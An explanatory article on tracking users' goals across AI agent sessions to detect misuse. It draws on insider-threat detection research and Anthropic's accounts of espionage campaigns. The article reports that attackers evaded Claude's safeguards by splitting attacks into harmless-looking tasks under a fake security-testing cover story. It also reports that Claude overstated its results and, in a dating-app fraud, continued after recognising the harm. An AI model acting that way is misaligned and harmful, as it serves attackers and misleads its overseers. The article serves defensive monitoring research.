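# Tracking a user's goals across long-running AI agent work to detect misuse

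## What it means to track a goal across agent sessions

AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. The companies that supply them watch for misuse, which is when the person directing an AI system deliberately uses it to cause harm. Most monitors look at one request or one conversation at a time. Tracking a user's goals across sessions is a proposed addition in which a monitor would keep some record of the user's earlier requests and check each new request against it, in the hope of detecting a harmful aim that no single request reveals.

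An invented example shows the appeal and the main difficulty of tracking a goal across sessions. A salesperson at a software company uses an agent at work. On Monday, the salesperson asks it to find the shared folders that hold customer contracts. On Wednesday, they ask it to put customers' names, prices and renewal dates into one spreadsheet, and on Friday, to draft a friendly letter introducing a new consulting firm to those customers. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they look like the work of someone about to resign and take the customer list to a rival business. Suppose the same requests come instead from a sales manager whose employer is opening a consulting arm and wants existing customers to hear about it. The two records could be identical word for word, because the facts that distinguish the two people, who owns the new firm and whether anyone approved the letter,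 are not in the record.

### Agents, sessions and monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far, which is its context, and produces either text or a call to a tool. The tool's output joins the conversation for the next step. A session is one continuous run of an agent or conversation, after which the system clears the context. For instance, *Using agent memory*, by the AI company Anthropic, says that a session with its hosted agents starts fresh by default and that anything the agent built up disappears at the end.

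That is inconvenient for long projects, so developers add persistent memory in the form of notes, files or stored facts that an agent can read in later sessions. Anthropic's version is a folder of text documents that the agent opens and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. It might hold a user's preferences, a project's conventions or a list of past mistakes. These notes are meant to make the agent more useful, but they also record what somebody has been working on. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a paper on an experimental misuse detector of the same name, calls memory a double-edged sword because it is an easy place to check for misuse, but if an attacker compromises it, the damage carries over from session to session.

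Clearing context matters for security because of decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues formally define it as turning a harmful intent *h* into a series of sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single one does. Isak and Dressman point out that the attacker retains information between conversations while the agent does not. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities used AI models at each stage of recruitment, asking for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions. Millions of honest applicants ask for the same things, so the provider had to reason over many sequences of requests to detect the fraud.

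A stateless monitor judges each request or session alone. Even a monitor that reads a very long conversation in full is stateless if it keeps nothing for the next judgment. A stateful monitor carries information from earlier requests, sessions or accounts into its next judgment. Designs differ in how far back and how widely they look. The defense that Brown and Sabbaghi's group proposed in 2025 reasons over a buffer of past queries and responses under one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that gathers evidence from many accounts, because an attacker can open new ones.

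The property that such monitors are meant to detect has no settled name. "Goal continuity" is a convenient label for the degree to which a user's separate requests and sessions serve one underlying aim, but a search for it will turn up little of the relevant research. Researchers write about stateful monitoring or, as Azarafrooz (2026) does in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, "cross-session" threats. Isak and Dressman also use "longitudinal", a word for studies that follow the same people over time.

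### Counting hits and mistakes

Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belong to people engaged in misuse. A monitor flags 108 accounts, of which 8 are real cases and 100 are innocent.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real misuse that the monitor catches | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of innocent cases that it flags | 100 of 9,990, or about 1% |
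| Precision | share of flagged cases that are real misuse | 8 of 108, or about 7% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the people the monitor flags did nothing wrong, because the base rate (how common misuse is among everything the monitor examines) is one in a thousand.

In Isak and Dressman's tests, a detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 44.6% (the share of attacks it caught). Magnet, which combines a user's sessions, reached a recall of 75.0%. But the 336 test scenarios were a deliberately balanced mix, so the precision figure would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where attacks are scarce. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the mix and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of innocent records. Even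 a 10% rate is high by commercial standards, and in the example above it would put 999 innocent account holders under suspicion.

A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on the unit counted. Brown and Bhargav's group counts an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but counts false positives per conversation. Their ordinary, stateless monitor caught essentially all attacks confined to one context at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. If those errors were independent, an innocent user with twenty sessions would have roughly a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster on certain users and kinds of work, so some people would get fewer false alarms and others more. Either way, tracking across sessions means judging a person, and the chance of wrongly flagging that person can be too high even when the rate per session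 looks tolerable.

Recall, as usually defined, also doesn't measure timing, so a warning counts as a success even if it arrives after the data has been stolen. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal. A flag on the opening message gets no credit because the user has not yet done anything to justify it. The monitors they tested timed their flags poorly on decomposition attacks by this standard, including monitors that did well on conventional measures.

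### Intent, inferred goals and capability

"Tracking a goal" can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which of them a monitor should record.

One is stated intent: what users say they want, and why. The salesperson in the example might write that the spreadsheet is for a quarterly review. Azarafrooz argues for reading prompts closely because older security software, including user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), which learns how each user or machine normally behaves and flags departures, sees only events such as a failed login or a file transfer. With an agent, the plan often appears in plain language before any event takes place. Azarafrooz gives this argument a mathematical form. Let *G* be the attacker's goal, *P* the prompts, *E* what the agent executes and *L* the resulting logs. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage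 before it, then

I(*G*; *P*) ≥ I(*G*; *E*) ≥ I(*G*; *L*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) measures how much knowing *Y* reveals about *X*. Information about the goal can get lost on the way from prompt to log, but no later stage can add any.

The inequality is correct given its assumption, but it limits only how much information is present, not how easily a monitor can extract it. A user with something to hide will choose prompts that make extraction hard. The assumption is also doubtful in practice, because a resignation letter or a fraudulent payment card is evidence of a user's goal but never passes through a prompt.

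Because people can easily reframe a prompt, Isak and Dressman conclude that a monitor should track capability instead. They define capability as something an interaction produced, as shown by the model's response or a tool's result, that could become harmful when combined with things obtained elsewhere. In the office example, this is the spreadsheet, which lists every customer and price regardless of the reason the salesperson gives for wanting it. But the honest sales manager has the same spreadsheet, so capability is good evidence of what a person could now do and weak evidence of what that person will do. Isak and Dressman accept that intent still matters, and they want to keep the two signals separate so that an organization can weigh them differently.

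The inferred goal lies between the two, and is a monitor's best explanation of a series of actions. Nobody in the example mentions leaving for a competitor, so a monitor would have to infer that from the order and combination of the requests. This is closest to what goal continuity means, but it is also where a monitor can make its worst mistakes, because a plausible story will fit many innocent records. In a set of test cases, Azarafrooz separates realistic innocent activity that resembles an attack from innocent activity that nobody would find suspicious, and reports false alarms for each. The sales manager belongs in the first group. Testing a monitor only on the second group, with cases such as cooking questions and holiday plans, will make it seem much better than it is.

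### A goal that persists and a goal that suddenly changes

A long record of an account's activity can reveal a harmful aim pursued over days or weeks, but it can also reveal an abrupt change in what the account is used for. If an account is used for payroll reports for a year and then one night is used to probe other companies' servers, the most likely explanation may be that someone else is using it.

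*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic signed users of its Claude models out of their accounts after malware had stolen their login sessions. (A login session is the period for which a website keeps a person signed in, and is unrelated to an agent's session.) The malware copied the small file a browser uses to show that its owner has already logged in. A thief who presents that file gets the owner's access without a password or a second authentication step. Anthropic also removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorized charges.

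Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more serious case. Criminals stole a company's AI API keys, the codes that let software use a model, from its software vendors. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anyone who read the activity under that key as the work of a single customer would have badly misjudged that customer. Both cases show that the person using an account or key can change, but neither is evidence that a monitor can detect the change by looking at goals.

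To find a persistent aim, a monitor looks for what an account's sessions have in common, and to find a break, it compares recent sessions with a baseline of past behavior. The two patterns also call for different responses, because a persistent harmful aim points to the account's owner, whereas a break may mean that the owner is a victim who needs a new password. Like a suspicious sequence, a break can have innocent explanations, because people change jobs, take on new projects and lend their accounts to colleagues.

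### Who can see the record

No single party sees everything a user does with agents. The model provider, the user's employer and the cloud company that hosts the model may each see part of it.

The provider is in the best position to compare many customers if it keeps their data. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Automated systems review them, and approved staff can read them only through a controlled path that logs each access. By November 2026, the list of models under this policy, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, included Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some customers have had zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. For these customers, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention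 for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually, which makes them stateless. OpenAI is testing a system that would look across interactions and tell its staff only the type and severity of a problem, not the content.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud host, the model's provider may never receive the record. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* states that, for the Claude Fable models, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. Some customers can get an exemption from retention. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that an automated classifier has already flagged, according to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If each piece of a decomposed task seems harmless,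 the classifier flags none of them, and AWS keeps nothing for a stateful monitor to put together later.

Employers see fewer people than AI providers do, but in far more detail. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a tool that lets corporate customers collect transcripts of their staff's agent sessions, including prompts, responses and tool activity, each tied to a verified user and email address. The tool leaves out sessions that run through cloud hosts. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar tool for ChatGPT, which lets authorized administrators export conversation logs, even from chats that an employee has locked with a PIN. The logs last 30 days unless the employer downloads them. An employer also knows things that no provider does, such as who has just resigned and which projects have approval, and those facts would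 settle the case of the customer spreadsheet. However, an employer cannot see what an employee does on a private account at home.

Even a monitor with a complete record may not gain much from it. In Azarafrooz's tests, a model that received every prompt from every session in one long log still lost about half its recall when the attacks became visible only across sessions. The tests were small, with 54 scenarios in each set and only one family of models as the judge. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did find an advantage for stateful monitoring, but it shrank as the volume of innocent traffic grew. Stateful monitoring also puts some innocent people under suspicion and requires storing private conversations. The question is whether a longer record separates malicious from innocent users better than single requests do, and whether any improvement justifies these harms.

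## Insider threat detection and user behavior analytics

Employers faced a similar problem with insider threats long before they used AI agents. An insider threat is a person who harms an organization, deliberately or carelessly, through their authorized access to its systems. Such a person mostly does ordinary work, and even the harmful steps, like copying a folder, can look routine. Security teams search for these people with user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software, which is the existing tool most similar to a monitor that tracks the goals of an AI agent's user.

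### How the software scores a person

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) starts with logs. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes PRODIGAL, a research system built for ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The data came from monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company. The software recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing and browsing. PRODIGAL condensed each person's day into more than 100 numbers, such as the count of email attachments sent or the share of file activity that involved removable drives.

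The next step is to choose a baseline for normal behavior. A system can compare a person's activity on a given day with their activity on other days, with everyone else's activity that day, or with the activity of a peer group, such as people who share a manager or often email one another. Each baseline corrects for something different. For instance, comparing a person with everyone else on the same day keeps the system from flagging the whole company during a busy week.

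Suppose the salesperson from the earlier example opens 60 customer files on Wednesday. Over the past month they averaged 20 a day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8. A simple anomaly score counts how many standard deviations separate the new value from the average:

*z* = (60 − 20) / 8 = 5.

That is a very unusual day for this person. But many contracts are up for renewal that week, and the rest of the sales team averaged 50 files on the same Wednesday, with a standard deviation of 20. Compared with the team, the person's score is (60 − 50) / 20 = 0.5, which is not unusual. If the system averages the two scores, it gets 2.75, and whether an analyst sees the case depends on how everyone else scored.

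Most harmful activity consists of several mildly odd actions, so the system also has to combine weak indicators over time. Adding up all the scores would rank the busiest people highest. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a better method, from a system that Google has used since 2018. The system gives each access to a document, database table or internal service a score between 0 and 1, groups similar actions from the past seven days, and adds up the highest score from each group. Suppose the salesperson opened 60 contract files that scored 0.2 each, a pricing database that scored 0.5 and another team's product plans, which scored 0.6. The plain sum is 13.1 and the grouped score is 1.3. A colleague who opened only 100 contract files has a plain sum of 20 and a grouped score of 0.2, so only the grouped score ranks the salesperson higher.

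Finally, analysts investigate the people at the top of the list. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues), a later paper on the same system, stresses that analysts need a single ranking because they may not understand how dozens of separate detectors work. Some systems also use the analysts' verdicts to adjust their software. The University of Oxford detector described in *Validating an insider threat detection system* (Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues) adjusts its model when an analyst accepts or rejects an alert.

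### Tests on real employees

To test PRODIGAL on known insiders, an independent team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added matching activity to the records of suitable employees. In the main scenario, three colleagues worked together to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The planted activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The PRODIGAL researchers treated all other activity as innocent and learned which activity was planted only after submitting their rankings.

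Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted user-day above a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best user-day detector reached 0.979 in October 2012, but a month contained roughly 130,000 user-days, so the average planted day still ranked behind about 2,700 innocent ones. Only 2 of October's 44 planted days were in that detector's top 50.

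The results for September, when there were 98 planted days, show how misleading the AUC can be:

| What the detector did | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared each person with their own other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Compared each person with everyone on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Looked for the leader of a small group stealing intellectual property | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

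Of the three detectors, the one with the lowest AUC was by far the most useful to an analyst with time to review 500 cases. It also came closest to tracking goals. The researchers based it on an imagined "ambitious leader" who recruits colleagues to steal different parts of a product. It combined each person's file activity with that of the people they messaged, and counted certain phrases in the messages. The researchers did not know what CERT's team had planted, but it turned out to be similar to the scenario they had imagined. Even so, half of the planted days were missing from the detector's top 5,000.

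Guessing the goal in advance works less well when there are many possible goals. Goldberg and colleagues tested PRODIGAL on 16 months of data with 54 planted cases covering 28 scenarios. A combined ranking from many general detectors beat the detectors designed for particular scenarios, and came within 5% of the best single detector chosen with hindsight. That comparison used the AUC, which they concede may be a poor measure for this problem. They also could not measure the system's true precision or recall, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were doing anything malicious.

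Facade's test was larger and closer to real conditions. Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks trying to find sensitive information on subjects such as unreleased hardware or AI research, using methods they chose themselves. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to their activity, which was mixed in with the normal work of a company with more than 100,000 employees. If analysts had investigated the ten people Facade ranked as most suspicious each day, they would have reached three or four of the fifteen attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that analysts would recognize any attacker they investigated, so real performance could be lower.

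For a company of that size, ten investigations a day is a small workload, and catching a quarter of attackers with it is a good result. However, the volunteers had instructions to look outside their normal area of work, which is the kind of behavior Facade detects best. Kantchelian's group acknowledge that Facade cannot catch an employee who steals files directly relevant to their own job, and say that Google relies on other defenses for that.

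### What synthetic data hides

Few companies will share records like these, so most researchers work with simulated ones. The most popular source is the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, from the same Carnegie Mellon group. *Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper on a detector that uses a language model, describes two versions. The smaller one simulates 1,000 employees over 18 months, with 32.8 million activities, and domain experts added 7,316 abnormal activities for 70 of the employees. So 7% of the staff are malicious, about 35 times the share in the PRODIGAL data. *Insight-LLM* trains on the first year and tests on the last six months, which is sensible but doesn't make the simulated employees more realistic.

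The dataset's innocent activity is unrealistic, which is a bigger problem than the number of malicious users. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators generated it by sampling randomly from assumed probabilities, whereas real employees' behavior is far more varied and unpredictable. A detector can learn the simulated routine well and then raise many more false alarms in a real company. Even on this easier data, published false-positive rates are often around 1%, which the researchers consider unusable at Google's scale.

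Simulated logs are also less messy than real ones. Agrafiotis and colleagues first tested the Oxford detector on simulations with at most 300 employees and 20,000 log entries a day. They then tried it on the file records of a multinational with 16,000 employees, one of whom had admitted to an insider attack. These records had more than 750,000 entries a day, out of order and without job roles, and some entries in the company's logs did not identify a user. Several of the measures that had worked in the simulations no longer made sense. The researchers used only the 44,000 daily entries from users who had logged in.

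Older detectors mostly count events. Language models can get around this limit because they can read a chat message and a login record together. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests such models on 2,904 records from a simulated company, 96.4% of which are noise. It includes kinds of evidence that the CERT data lacks, such as signs that someone manipulated a colleague and records from the service that handles employee logins. One scenario can be solved only by a model that keeps track of context across a gap between events, as a stateful monitor must. *OrgForge-IT* also addresses contradictions in records written by language models. A model might date an incident to 3 a.m. in a chat thread and 9 a.m. in a work ticket, and without a separate account of what happened, nobody could tell which was right.

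But in such a small dataset, about one record in 28 matters, compared with about one activity in 4,500 in the smaller CERT version. Doing well on it therefore doesn't show that a model can search a real company's logs. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models both to write the system logs, with 1% of entries showing an insider threat, and to detect the threats. Models may recognize suspicious log entries written by another model more easily than the traces of a real employee.

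Language models can also explain in fluent prose why they flagged somebody. An employer might take the explanation as evidence of a motive, but it can be false even when the alarm is correct. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines models that work on the CERT data. It shows that a small choice in the analysis, made by someone who already knows the outcome, can erase or reverse a conclusion. It therefore distinguishes claims about how well a model predicts, claims about its internal workings, and claims about people.

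### Motives and warning signs

Psychologists and counterintelligence specialists have approached the problem from the other end, by studying people who turned out to be insiders. The best-known result is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out in a CIA journal in 2015. It has four elements:

- **Personal predispositions**, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric condition that affects judgment, or ties to hostile groups.
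- **Stressors**, such as debt, a bereavement or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviors** that colleagues could notice, such as arguments, unexplained absences or security violations.
- **Problematic responses by the organization**, such as ignoring the behavior or dismissing the person abruptly.

The risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate, usually in about this order. Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could score each factor and compare the total with known cases. The total is much like a UEBA score, but most of the evidence comes from the person's life rather than their computer.

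In one study of people who spied for foreign governments, 92% had at least one negative event at work before they handed over secrets. In another, of insiders who attacked computer systems, 80% had already come to their employer's attention for concerning behavior. These figures give the share of offenders who had a warning sign, but an employer needs to know what share of people with a warning sign will become offenders. Many loyal employees have had a bad review or argued with a colleague. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established".

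Intent also proved hard to infer because computer logs often lack the decisive facts. Shaw and Sellers quote an Army employee convicted of espionage who committed most of it during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer. A count of his file accesses would not reveal her illness. Similarly, Senator and colleagues point out that innocent explanations may depend on personnel records, project assignments or working hours. Another reason is that anomaly detectors do not measure intent. Agrafiotis and colleagues note that alerts from these detectors indicate anomalous behavior, which is not always suspicious. For example, an employee's behavior after changing jobs within a company may be more anomalous than a thief's.

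An employer that handles a flag badly may also push a troubled employee further toward the behavior the flag was meant to predict. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

More recent work puts greater weight on the steps insiders take. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* includes "crime scripts", the typical sequences of actions that accompany an insider's offense. The Oxford project broke more than 120 cases into individual attack steps and charted the most common routes to goals such as fraud. Both are attempts to recognize a goal from the order of the actions that serve it, without first explaining the person. This part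 of insider research comes closest to goal continuity.

### Customers compared with employees

A provider that wants to apply these methods to its customers has a clear advantage because it can read their plain-language prompts, as Azarafrooz recommends. Facade uses only records of who opened what, not the contents of documents or the text of database queries. PRODIGAL had emails and instant messages, but its detectors checked them for features such as angry language and certain phrases.

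The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a hypothetical malicious employee who asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and, in the same sentence, to delete some security logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does. A log of file changes would show only a maintenance agent deleting files. The prompt shows who asked for the deletion and how they presented it, although an analyst would still have to decide whether the employee was hiding something or just tidying up.

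The advantage is limited because insider detection looks for departures from a mostly legitimate history, which a malicious customer may not have if they opened the account solely for misuse. Kantchelian and colleagues tested the effect of having attacks in the history by adding copies of the attack events to Facade's training data as normal activity. With up to four copies, Facade could still rank some attack events among the top 1 in 100,000. With 256 or more, its ranking was worse than chance. An account used only for misuse is an extreme case of the same problem.

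A provider could instead compare a new account with other customers. In the PRODIGAL results for September, comparing each person with everyone on the same day put far more planted days in the top 500 than comparing each person with their own history. This suggests that a detector can find some misuse without a personal baseline, though the result comes from one month of data and a narrow set of scenarios, so it may not hold elsewhere.

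However, the provider can make a good comparison only if it knows whom to compare the customer with. Facade represents each person by their job type and by the people they meet, review code with and share a manager with. It can therefore handle a new employee without retraining, because the company knows the person's role and team from the start. An AI provider may have only an email address and a payment card. If a new customer asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a website, the right peer group could be professional security testers or criminals, and the provider often can't tell which. It also may not know who owns the website, whereas an employer knows who owns its files and who normally opens them.

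When several employees with similar coworkers open similar things at about the same time, Facade treats this as a sign of a shared business purpose and removes those events from its results. For one type of data, this filter cut false positives more than twentyfold at the strictest settings. The filter is safe within a company because compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. This reasoning does not apply to a public AI service, where one person may control many accounts, so similar activity across accounts can be a warning sign.

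The user's employer is in a better position than the agent's provider, because it has months of the user's ordinary work for comparison and issues the accounts itself. If it also collects agent transcripts, it can add the user's stated tasks to the data UEBA already uses. Goal tracking therefore resembles insider threat detection much more closely when a company monitors its own staff than when a provider monitors the public.

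### When the profiled entity is an agent

Security teams increasingly have to decide what normal behavior means for an AI agent itself. Facade's method does not apply directly because agents have no meetings or managers. Kantchelian and colleagues call it an open question how to describe agents in a way that a detector could use.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another agent. Organizations should then record the agent's prompts, tool calls, memory use and decisions, and build a baseline of its behavior. Two other recommended checks resemble goal tracking. Organizations should flag cases where an agent's stated intentions do not match its actions, and watch for "goal drift" by comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved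 description of its purpose before it acts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* already requires Australian government agencies to monitor individual agents continuously, and lists goal drift among the things they may look for.

It is hard to set a baseline for an agent's behavior because the same prompt can lead it to take different actions on different occasions, so some variation is not a sign of misuse. Agent logs are also long and repetitive, which makes it hard to extract useful information from them. The agencies also warn that a hijacked agent can steal data through its legitimate access while appearing to work normally, and that detectors trained on normal behavior may miss a criminal who takes over an agent's credentials.

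Goal drift is easier to define for an agent than for a person, because whoever deploys the agent can write down its purpose. If a company's invoice agent starts reading personnel files, the company can compare that with the approved purpose without guessing at a motive. But this check is designed to catch agents that depart from their instructions, and in deliberate misuse the instructions themselves are harmful. A provider that sells a general-purpose agent to the public also has no approved purpose to compare with, since each customer decides what the agent should do. If a customer gives the agent a harmful goal on the first day and pursues it for weeks, there will be no drift to detect.

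## Two attack campaigns recognized across many sessions

Anthropic has described two hacking campaigns whose operators had a harmful goal from the start and used its Claude models to pursue it over many sessions. Both are good test cases for goal tracking, because the operators split their work into smaller tasks and kept records that let the agent pick up where it left off. Anthropic's accounts are fairly clear about what the operators did, but much less clear about how the company noticed them.

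### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes, with high confidence, is backed by the Chinese state. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it has observed abusing AI.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The group broke into a handful of them.

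The operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude that ran most of each attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic adds that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per attack, for instance to approve the move from studying a target to breaking in. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

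Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. Their framework also split each attack into technical tasks that, by Anthropic's account, looked legitimate in isolation. The two tricks reinforced each other, because real security testers do many of the same tasks and the cover story gave each one an innocent explanation.

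The attackers' own records were most of what connected the sessions. The framework tracked each attack's progress and collected results from many sessions, while Claude wrote organized notes on what it had found and taken. An attack could therefore resume after an interruption without anyone reconstructing its progress, and one operator could hand it to another. These notes are the most obvious evidence that the sessions belonged to one campaign. The shared cover story, tools and targets may also have helped link them, but Anthropic does not say which of these its investigators relied on.

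Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Graham testified that this was within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm, and that an automated system had prompted an immediate human investigation. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The group therefore had at most about 24 days between its first confirmed attack and the end of these bans, and probably lost some accounts sooner.

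### What set off the alarm

Anthropic's only explanation in its report is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Graham told Congress that the company has several systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or code. Graham said one of these systems raised the alarm, but did not say which one.

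This leaves at least three possibilities. A system may have recognized that many requests served one aim, which would be goal tracking. It may have counted suspicious requests until they passed some limit, which requires memory but no understanding of the goal. Or a stateless monitor, which judges each request separately, may have flagged one by chance. If such a monitor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of recognizing each harmful request, and those chances are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 harmful requests has a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, so even a stateless monitor could have detected a long attack.

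The speed of the requests shows that software was making them, but it is weak evidence of misuse because an honest company's agents can work just as fast.

Anthropic also leaves out how many accounts the group used, how investigators linked them, and whether earlier warnings were ignored. After the attack, it said it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous cyberattacks early and developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. Presumably its existing systems did neither well enough. The case is therefore good evidence that investigators can piece together a campaign after an alarm, but much weaker evidence that tracking a user's goals across sessions can raise the alarm.

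A monitor probably could not have recognized the goal from a single request, if Anthropic is right that each task looked legitimate. A whole session might have revealed more. For example, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A security tester has to show that a client's data is exposed, but has little reason to rank it by its usefulness to a spy. The list of targets was more suspicious still, since few testing firms would work for government agencies, chemical manufacturers and banks in several countries at the same time. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that list was visible in one account's history or only across several accounts.

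The alarm came too late for some victims. The group had already taken data from some of the organizations it broke into, and Anthropic found signs that it had passed its access on to other teams. Banning Claude accounts could not undo the theft or any transfer of access.

Claude often overstated its results, and sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work. This slowed the attackers down, because they had to check everything. Because of these errors, a monitor also cannot treat an agent's notes as a reliable record of what an attacker has obtained.

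### The operation against about 50 organizations

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group it calls GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. Two were computing undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organizations, including businesses in education, retail, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies.

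A lead agent divided the work among many subagents, which ran in parallel. The group had separate lines of work for breaking into networks, studying foreign governments' systems, looking for flaws in security products, writing malware and collecting intelligence from public sources. Some of this work continued while the members were away. For instance, thirteen agents gathered public documents and social media material on a schedule.

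Between sessions, the group kept lists of targets, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions for the agents. Each round of reconnaissance added findings to the project's memory, and these findings supplied new targets for the next round.

A monitor would have seen much more of the goal in some sessions than in others. Sessions spent collecting public documents or looking for flaws in security products could have seemed legitimate, since many honest people do both. A session that resumed a break-in could have revealed more, because an agent must read saved notes into its context to use them. Even a stateless monitor that read the whole session would have seen any targets and stolen credentials the agent loaded. Persistent memory thus partly undoes decomposition, although an authorized tester's notes might also contain targets and passwords.

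The group's goal was clearest from two lines of work taken together. It developed ways to exploit several families of network and security equipment, and it tried to break into government organizations that used the same equipment. The research alone could have been legitimate and an attempted break-in alone could have passed for a test, but the combination is very hard to explain innocently. A stateful monitor would have had a real advantage here, provided that it could link both to the same people.

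Anthropic does not say whether this connection led it to detect the group. It also does not say what the first signal was, when the operation took place or how many accounts were involved. It says only that it banned the accounts associated with the group and added monitoring to find related activity. Detection came late, after the group had taken hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. One line of research produced more than a dozen possible security flaws in a single month, so the group evidently had weeks to work.

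The group's exact goal is hard to determine, even with all this evidence. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the public material the group collected matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. Yet the members concentrated their own hands-on efforts on victims inside China, which one would not expect of spies working for Beijing, and at least one of them was looking for a job. A long record can show that sessions belong together and that the work is harmful without revealing whom it serves. That uncertainty hardly matters for a decision to ban the accounts, but it would matter a great deal in deciding whether to treat the case as student crime or as an act of a foreign state.

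### One session, one account or many accounts

Another case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a China-based studio that used Claude to play most of the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic says explicitly that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange, because the studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play service. That may be slightly too strong, since in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning had identified the harm and Claude had continued anyway. Still, the fraud consisted largely of running thousands of such characters while telling customers they were real, which a monitor reading one conversation could not have known.

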